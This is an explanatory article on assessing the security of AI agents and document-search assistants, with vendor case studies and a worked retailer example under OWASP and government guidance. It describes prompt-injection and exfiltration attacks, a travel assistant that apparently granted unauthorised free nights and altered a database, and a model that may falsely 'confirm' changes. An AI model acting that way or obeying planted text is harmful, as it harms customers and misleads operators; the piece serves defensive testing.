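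Palo Alto Networks built the target and ran the scans for this demonstration, and it sells the product that performed better. The agent was also unusually exposed, with a content filter that blocked only three keywords and a database tool that accepted queries exactly as written. A better-designed agent might have received a low score from both scans. Still, this one resisted every request for unsafe content but let a user alter other people's accounts. The company's proposed fixes include checking authorisation in the tools themselves.

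### Milliman's travel agent

The consulting firm Milliman also built its own target, a fictional assistant that books holidays in Cornwall, described in *Securing AI agents* (2026). DeepKeep, an outside AI security company, tested the assistant through its public endpoint without seeing the code. An automated agent ran large numbers of attacks, and DeepKeep's researchers carried out the more complicated conversations by hand.

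DeepKeep reported nine findings. Three mainly concern the assistant's answers. It invented a story about conflict between residents and tourists, wrote code on request, and answered a weather question outside its permitted area. The other six concern the application's data, tools or money. The assistant revealed its database queries, disclosed booking details for a supposed third party, and called a tool so often that an outside service reached its usage limit. It also reportedly inserted fake records, changed the database's structure and granted a free night without authorisation.

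The count of nine findings depends partly on how DeepKeep divided the results, since two of them involve adding a column to the database. The published descriptions also leave some doubt about what happened. In one, the assistant "confirmed" that it had added the column, but a model can produce such a confirmation without having made the change. Milliman says the full report contains detailed traces, which might show whether the column was added. A tester with access only to the chat would need someone at the client to check the database.

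Milliman's summary says attacks succeeded across "virtually the entire OWASP taxonomy" of ten risk categories for agents, but the body of the paper says more than half of the categories, and its nine findings cover six. Milliman also repeats CodeWall's disputed total for McKinsey's chat messages as fact.

Milliman's own tests included an attack on other customers through stored data. A hotel owner put false information about competing hotels into the owner's database entry. When another customer asked about rooms, the assistant retrieved the entry and said only the owner's hotel was available.

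DeepKeep also sells a firewall for AI agents, which Milliman tested only on users' messages. It blocked 94 per cent of attacks and 4 per cent of legitimate requests. An attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.94^10). The firewall could not have caught the hotel owner's false entry by checking the later customer's message, which was an ordinary question. Milliman therefore recommends monitoring and further checks on tool calls and replies.

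## What an application assessment has to cover

A tester with access to Milliman's database could have checked whether the travel assistant had changed it. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends many checks of this kind, in which the tester examines a component directly instead of relying on the model's output.

Its advice is to divide an application into layers so that testers can report which parts they examined and how thoroughly. It uses four layers for agents and five for document search.

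| Part of the application | Layer | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model reasoning | Whether planted text can change the agent's goal |
| Agent | Tool execution | Whether a tool runs calls it should reject, or accepts altered details |
| Agent | Infrastructure | Gateway controls, exposed passwords and keys, integrity of logs |
| Agent | Communication between agents | Whether someone can alter messages or impersonate an agent |
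| Document search | Ingestion | Who can add documents, and whether a malicious file can attack the software that reads it |
| Document search | Indexing | Who can change the search index, and whether deleted documents leave it |
| Document search | Retrieval | Whether each search respects the user's rights |
| Document search | Prompt assembly | Whether the application keeps fetched text separate from its own instructions |
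| Document search | Output | Whether the answer discloses data or carries harmful links or code |

An attack can pass through several layers. For example, a planted document enters at ingestion but may do its harm at tool execution. The layers don't cover most of the ordinary website around the assistant, so an assessment also needs conventional penetration testing.

### A retailer's support assistant

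Suppose an online retailer has a support assistant that searches a collection of public help pages, product pages written by outside sellers, and private staff notes. The assistant also looks up orders and issues refunds as store credit. Refunds of up to £100 need no approval. A second agent assesses the refund requests that the assistant passes on, and software called the tool gateway receives every tool call and either runs or rejects it.

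The assessment starts with a threat model. The tester lists the agents, tools, data sources and trust boundaries, and every place where outside text can enter. For the retailer, those places include the chat window, sellers' product pages, tool output and the messages between the two agents.

The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to confirm that each control works in normal conditions before they attack it. Suppose an application should require approval for refunds over £100, and a tester gets a £500 refund without approval. The attack may have defeated the limit, or the developers may never have switched it on. An ordinary request for a £101 refund would show whether the limit was on.

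### Logins and the identity of the user

Testers can examine the login much as they would on any other website. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* explains that authentication, filters and rate limits still behave predictably in an AI product, so conventional tests work on them. Testers list every page and endpoint the retailer exposes, including old test accounts and staff consoles, and try each one without a login and then with the wrong kind of account. This check could have found Lilli's open endpoints and the Bondu console that admitted any Google user.

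The application also has to keep track of the customer's identity after login. ISC2's *Secure RAG Pipeline as a Data Access Layer* (2026) describes a recurring flaw called collapsed identity, in which users sign in to the AI application but the database cannot distinguish between them. If the assistant queries the retailer's order database through a shared account, the database may return any order the assistant requests. A tester can sign in as two test customers and check which identity the database records for each. If it records the same account both times, some other component has to check whose order it is, and the tester needs to find and test that component.

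A draft chapter of an OWASP standard, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, includes a precise rule for agents that act on someone's behalf. The application must consider the agent's permissions and the user's rights separately, and refuse the action if either is insufficient:

allowed actions = (actions the agent may take) ∩ (actions the user may take)

The symbol ∩ means that an action has to be in both sets. If the assistant has permission only for order lookups and refunds, it can't change prices for a manager at the retailer, even if she has the right to change them herself. If the assistant has permission to read every order, it can read only a customer's own orders when it acts for that customer.

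An agent's access rights can also change during a task. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests temporarily giving an agent a more powerful role and checking whether someone can manipulate it into keeping the extra access afterwards.

### Requests that bypass the model

To test the refund tool, the tester signs in as one test customer and, bypassing the model, sends the gateway a correctly formatted request to refund another customer's order. If the gateway accepts it, the retailer's system has a flaw, however well the model behaves.

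Testing through the chat window answers this question less clearly. If the tester asks for the refund and no money moves, the model may have refused to make the request, or the gateway may have blocked it. If the model refused, the tester has learned nothing about the gateway. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends testing the checks on tool calls independently of the model. It adds that a control that exists only in the system prompt provides no enforcement against injection.

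The retailer's gateway accepts requests only from the assistant, so customers can't reach it directly, but an attacker can manipulate the assistant into sending a request. The direct test shows what would happen in that case. The tester should still try the whole attack, through the chat and through a planted document, because its difficulty affects how urgently the retailer needs to fix the flaw.

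These direct tests can take little effort. Suppose the retailer has four kinds of user (visitors, customers, sellers and support staff) and six tool actions. Trying each action as each kind of user, once on the user's own record and once on somebody else's, takes 4 × 6 × 2 = 48 requests. A program can send them in minutes and repeat them after every software update. If the gateway applies fixed rules, one request per case is usually enough, whereas a model might behave differently when the same request is repeated.

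Under the draft OWASP chapter, the gateway's rules should restrict the values an agent may supply as well as the tools it may use. For the retailer, those values include the refund amount and the receiving account. The draft also requires application code or a dedicated policy engine to make all access decisions, so a statement by the model that "the user is allowed to do this" should have no effect on them.

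Some products connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *OWASP AISVS 1.0* (Beard) lists controls for these connections, such as checking the access token on every request, authorising each tool separately and screening a tool's responses for injected instructions. The server that runs the tools can also have conventional flaws, including SQL injection, which a tester could miss by sending only well-formed requests.

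### Document access rights

The retailer's customers should be able to search help and product pages, but not staff notes. To check this, the tester queries the search index directly with different users' credentials and compares the results with the permissions on the original documents. A staff note in a customer's search results counts as a failure, whatever the model does with it.

Testers without access to the index can approximate this check with two accounts. AppSec Labs recommends giving each account distinctive documents, then asking from one account questions that only the other's documents can answer. The wording should vary so that the search matches the content of the question rather than a document's name. The assistant might leak information subtly, by citing a document that the user can't open or by declining to answer but naming the file it found.

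An application may have more than one way to search, such as comparing meanings, matching keywords, filtering by date or combining these methods. FINOS, an open-source organisation for financial services, has published a control that requires document-level access rules on every search method. If the retailer's developers later add a keyword search and forget to apply the rules to it, it can expose the staff notes even though the older search passes its test.

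#### Documents from outside

The tester then checks who can add text to the collection, using the same access a realistic attacker would have. At the retailer, that means signing in as a seller and editing a product page. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending the edited page through the real ingestion process and confirming that it appears in search results before testing whether the model follows it. Without that check, a failed attack could mean either that the model ignored the planted instruction or that it never received it.

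The planted page should also compete with genuine ones on realistic questions. A tester who forces it to rank first every time will learn how the model handles it but not how often a customer would encounter it. Low-ranking pages need testing too, since some applications reorder results before passing them to the model.

The application may trust some documents more than others, based on labels such as author, date or source. A tester can check whether a seller can forge those labels, for instance by making a product page look like an official refund policy. This test concerns prompt assembly, because the damage depends on how the application presents the page to the model.

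#### Deleted documents and stored text

If the retailer withdraws a staff note or restricts access to it, the search index and any temporary copies should reflect the change. A tester can check this by deleting a test document and searching for it again, since the assistant may still quote it after the original is gone.

Many search components also store embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends giving a tester direct read access to the store, as if an attacker had stolen a backup, and having them try to reconstruct the passages from their embeddings. Chat prompts cannot replace this test because it does not involve the assistant.

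### Paths by which data can leave

The retailer's assistant reads private orders and text from outside sellers, so it has two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The third is a way to send data out, so the tester lists every one the assistant has, including confirmation emails, tools that make web requests, links in answers and images that the customer's browser loads automatically. If the retailer allows images only from an approved list of sites, the tester checks who owns each site, because Salesforce's list contained a domain that anyone could buy.

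For each path, the tester plants a made-up order with a distinctive name and address, tries to make the assistant disclose it, and looks for those details at the destination. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a support ticket with a hidden instruction to fetch a password. The automated check in that example looks for a tool call that fetches the password, followed by one that sends data outside, instead of searching the assistant's reply.

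The same pattern can trigger alerts after launch. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends recording the order of tool calls, partly to detect sensitive operations that come after the assistant retrieves outside content. At the retailer, an alert should go off when the assistant opens a seller's page and then looks up 50 orders. The tester can cause this sequence and see whether anybody responds.

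The draft OWASP chapter also says that passwords and keys should never appear in anything the model can read. The application can supply them separately when a tool needs them. A tester checks for passwords and keys in the system prompt, the model's input and the details of tool calls.

### Agent actions and approvals

A refund of more than £100 should need approval from a member of staff. Under the draft OWASP chapter, the application must block privileged or irreversible actions until it has verified a person's approval. The approval screen must show the action's full details, such as the amount and recipient. Each approval should apply to one exact action, work once and then expire. A tester can get approval for a £150 refund and try to reuse it for a different order or a larger amount.

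The people who approve refunds can also make mistakes. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing whether urgent or confusing requests get past them, or whether they stop reading after too many. The software might pass every test while a tired employee approves a fraudulent refund. The retailer could reduce that risk by changing the approval process, rather than the model, so that staff see fewer, clearer requests.

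Some failures don't require an attacker. If the refund tool pays a customer but its confirmation never reaches the agent, the agent may try again and refund the customer twice. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing how the application handles tool errors, half-finished tasks and conversations too long for the model. The draft chapter adds limits on time, spending and steps, so that an agent caught in a loop stops.

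The retailer's second agent, which handles refunds, needs its own tests. A tester sends it a forged message that appears to come from the support assistant, or alters the amount in a genuine one. The refund agent should verify the sender and check the order for itself. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the support assistant can effectively approve refunds.

Finally, the tester inspects the logs. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends logging which agent acted, what it did, which record it acted on, whether a rule allowed the action and what the result was. The agent should not be able to change log entries, so the tester tries to make it delete or alter one. Good logs can help settle disputes like the one over how much of Lilli's data CodeWall's agent opened.

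### Eleven checks on the retailer's assistant

The table lists the main checks for the retailer. The last column applies if a jailbreak-only vendor sends its prompts through the finished product's chat window.

| Check | Layer | In a jailbreak-only report? |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone open staff pages without a staff account? | Conventional testing | No |
| Can a customer see another customer's order by changing its number? | Conventional testing | No |
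| Can a user talk the assistant out of its rules? | Model reasoning | Yes |
| Does the gateway reject a refund for somebody else's order? | Tool execution | No |
| Does a refund above £100 wait for a valid approval? | Tool execution | No |
| Can the agent alter its own logs? | Infrastructure | No |
| Does the refund agent reject a forged message? | Communication between agents | No |
| Can a seller's product page trigger a tool call? | Ingestion to tool execution | No |
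| Does a deleted document disappear from search? | Indexing | No |
| Does a customer's search ever return staff notes? | Retrieval | No, unless a reply happens to quote one |
| Can an answer send data to an outside site through an image? | Output | No, the judge reads only the text |

### How the OWASP guides differ

A vendor who offers to test "to OWASP standards" could mean several things, because OWASP projects publish different kinds of document.

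The AI Testing Guide is the closest to the AI Exchange's testing advice. According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, OWASP released version 1.0 in November 2025 as a method for testing four layers: the application, model, data and infrastructure. OWASP lists it as an incubator project, its label for younger projects. These layers differ from the AI Exchange's four layers for agents, so a vendor who claims to have tested "all four layers" needs to name them. Someone following the AI Testing Guide could cover all four of its layers without testing the messages between the retailer's two agents as a separate layer.

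OWASP describes version 1.0 of its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) as a catalogue of testable requirements. It has 191 of them in 12 chapters. A tester can use it to decide what the retailer's assistant ought to do, then use the AI Exchange or the Testing Guide to plan how to check it. The AISVS covers threats specific to AI. OWASP's older standard for web applications, the ASVS, deliberately leaves AI out of its latest major version, according to SoftwareMill's *What's new in ASVS 5.0*. The retailer would need both standards to cover conventional flaws, such as SQL injection in its order search, and AI-specific ones, such as an agent's misuse of refunds.

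The Top 10 lists are for raising awareness of common risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, illustrate most of the ten risks with real incidents, including EchoLeak as an example of someone hijacking an agent's goal. The others are:

- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privileges
- weaknesses in outside components
- unexpected execution of code
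- poisoning of an agent's memory
- insecure messages between agents
- failures that spread from one system to the next
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

A vendor can mark "misuse of tools" as tested after a single attempt, so covering all ten risks is weak evidence that the testing was thorough.

The separate list for language models also changed in 2026. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that experts still rank prompt injection first, even though relatively few of the recorded incidents involve it. The experts may be overrating the risk, or victims may not notice or report such attacks.

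SC Media lists improper output handling last of the ten risks, but the ranking describes applications in general. This risk could still be among the most serious for the retailer, because outside sellers can influence what appears in a customer's browser.

OWASP projects also disagree about what AI red teaming includes. The definition in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AI Red Teaming* centres on prompts, planted documents and long conversations, but also covers harmful tool use and approval steps. It states that an AI red teamer "does not run a port scan", a search for network services that a machine exposes. The AI Exchange, another OWASP project, recommends that testers combine AI red teaming with conventional testing. Either approach can work if the client knows which one the vendor follows and orders any missing tests from someone else.

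OWASP and other organisations are trying to reduce the overlap between AI security standards. SANS, a security training organisation, describes an initiative called MOSAIC that uses a shared set of terms to link the standards' controls.

### Guidance from governments

Two Singaporean agencies have published guidance that applies to finished AI products. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew on tests by more than 30 companies for its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The kit covers the risks of inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some of these risks but not for data leaks, because the sensitive data depend on what each application can access. A stock set of prompts can't include a retailer's customer names or the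 contents of its staff notes.

IMDA recommends testing an application's output first and then its components, particularly if the output is disappointing. The AI Exchange tests some components regardless of the output. The difference matters for document access rights, because IMDA's overview lists filters and the system prompt as the components to examine for data leaks, and puts retrieval tests under inaccurate answers. A developer who followed only the overview might see no staff notes in the retailer's answers and so never query the index as a different user.

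IMDA wrote the kit for applications that generate text and largely left agents for future work. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency covers agents in a separate document, which it finalised on 17 June 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the document as offering practical, voluntary controls for the owners of such systems.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary, and concerns how an organisation manages risk more than how a tester examines a refund tool. The OWASP material agrees with NIST's more specific advice to treat the model as untrusted, and with David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who emphasises safeguards outside the model.

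| Guidance | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | Test methods for each layer | Voluntary |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide 1.0 | Test methods for application, model, data and infrastructure | Voluntary |
| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | 191 requirements at three levels | Voluntary |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | Ten risks with examples | Voluntary |
| IMDA's starter kit | Tests for five risks in text applications | Voluntary |
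| Singapore's addendum on agents | Controls for system owners | Voluntary |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A structure for managing risk | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | A duty of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Binding for high-risk systems, not yet in application |

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some used in employment or critical infrastructure, to resist attempts to alter their behaviour. NVISO gave August 2026 as the starting date, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. A shop's support assistant probably falls outside the high-risk categories.

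Voluntary guidance can still influence formal standards and become binding through contracts. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, its material has shaped an international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, and the draft security standard for the AI Act. A buyer can also write specific AISVS requirements into a contract. OWASP recommends citing the version along with each requirement's number, because the numbers may change.

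### What the report has to state

A reader of the report should be able to tell what the tester examined, what happened and what remains unknown. This requires at least the following:

- **Configuration.** The report gives the versions of the model and software, the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, and the filters. These should match production. The retailer may prefer to test refunds on a copy with invented customers, in which case the report lists every difference between the copy and the real system.
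- **Runs and rates.** For anything that depends on the model, the report gives the number of attempts, the number of successes and the method of judging them. For a fixed rule, it gives the request and the response.
- **Severity.** The rating depends on the consequence for the retailer or its customers, and the report explains the reasoning.
- **Untested parts.** The report names every layer, document source and user role that the tester left out. The AI Exchange treats these gaps as findings.
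- **Retest.** The report gives the results of the same test after the fix, with the new versions and dates.

The AI Exchange suggests rating the severity of a flaw in an agent by how much the agent can do without a person, whether the effect lasts beyond the session, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. The same trick might cause a mistaken order lookup or a mistaken refund, but the two get different ratings. The retailer can cancel a refund if the store credit is unused, but it can't undo a lookup that revealed a customer's address to a stranger.

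Likelihood also matters, but testers can easily underestimate it. The AI Exchange advises them to assume that attackers already know the attack, and not to dismiss a severe outcome because it was rare in the test. A fast response can reduce the risk. If an alert lets staff freeze suspicious credit before anyone spends it, the retailer may reasonably accept an attack that occasionally works.

#### One finding in two reports

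Suppose a tester finds that customers can get refunds for other people's orders. A jailbreak-only report and a system-level security report would describe this weakness very differently.

| | Jailbreak-only report | Application assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Assistant agrees to forbidden refunds | Refund tool accepts other customers' orders |
| Evidence | 3 of 20 role-play prompts produced a reply that agreed to the refund | The gateway accepted 10 of 10 direct requests. Through the chat, 3 of 20 attempts put credit in the test attacker's account |
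| Severity | Medium, as a breach of policy | Critical, because any customer could take up to £100 per order without approval |
| Advice | Strengthen the system prompt | Make the gateway check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer |
| Retest | 1 of 20 prompts succeeded | The gateway rejected 10 of 10 direct requests. Through the chat, the model requested the refund in 4 of 20 attempts, and the gateway rejected all four |

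With only 20 attempts, chance could easily explain why jailbreak successes fell from three to one in the retest. Even if the new system prompt helped, a customer could keep trying until a refund went through.

In the application retest, the model made the forbidden request slightly more often than before, but none of those requests produced a refund, so the retailer can close the finding without waiting for a better model. The tester should also confirm that no other tool can issue the same refund, and that customers can still get refunds for their own orders. The AI Exchange calls this last check positive testing. It catches a gateway that passes the attack tests only because it rejects every request.

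### Matching the scope to the data and powers

A full assessment can cost several times as much as an automated prompt test, and many AI products don't justify the expense. IMDA says no single baseline suits every application, since a medical diagnosis tool needs far greater accuracy than a general enquiry service. OWASP's verification standard accounts for such differences with three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make important decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in production.

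The retailer could launch its assistant in stages and pay for more testing as the assistant gains access. At first, it might only answer questions using public help pages, with no login and no tools. The worst outcomes would then be false or offensive answers, a large bill from excessive use, or harm through a link or image in a reply. A jailbreak test would cover much of this. The tester would also check who can edit the help pages, how the browser displays answers, and whether a spending limit works.

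Adding order lookup makes customers' names and addresses accessible. The retailer would then need the identity and gateway tests, plus the search index tests once the collection includes staff notes. Adding refunds would also require the tests of approvals, repeated payments and messages between agents. The chat window might look the same at all three stages, though the risks differ greatly.

The design can reduce the scope too. If the refund tool can pay only the card the customer originally used, an attacker has much less to gain from refunding a stranger's order. If the staff notes are in a separate collection that the customer assistant can't reach, the tester needs to confirm only that separation, not the permissions on every note. These changes may cost less than the tests they replace, and they protect the retailer between tests.

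Application testing does require more work and access than a prompt test. The retailer's engineers have to create test accounts, explain the design and give the tester access to logs and the gateway. A small company that bought the whole product from a supplier may not have that access, and would have to ask the supplier for evidence or permission to test.

If the retailer can pay for only a few days of work, it would probably learn most from testing the gateway and the index directly. These tests need few attempts, give clear results, and will still apply whichever model the retailer uses next year. A small set of jailbreak and injection attempts could then show how easily an attacker might reach any weakness those tests found.
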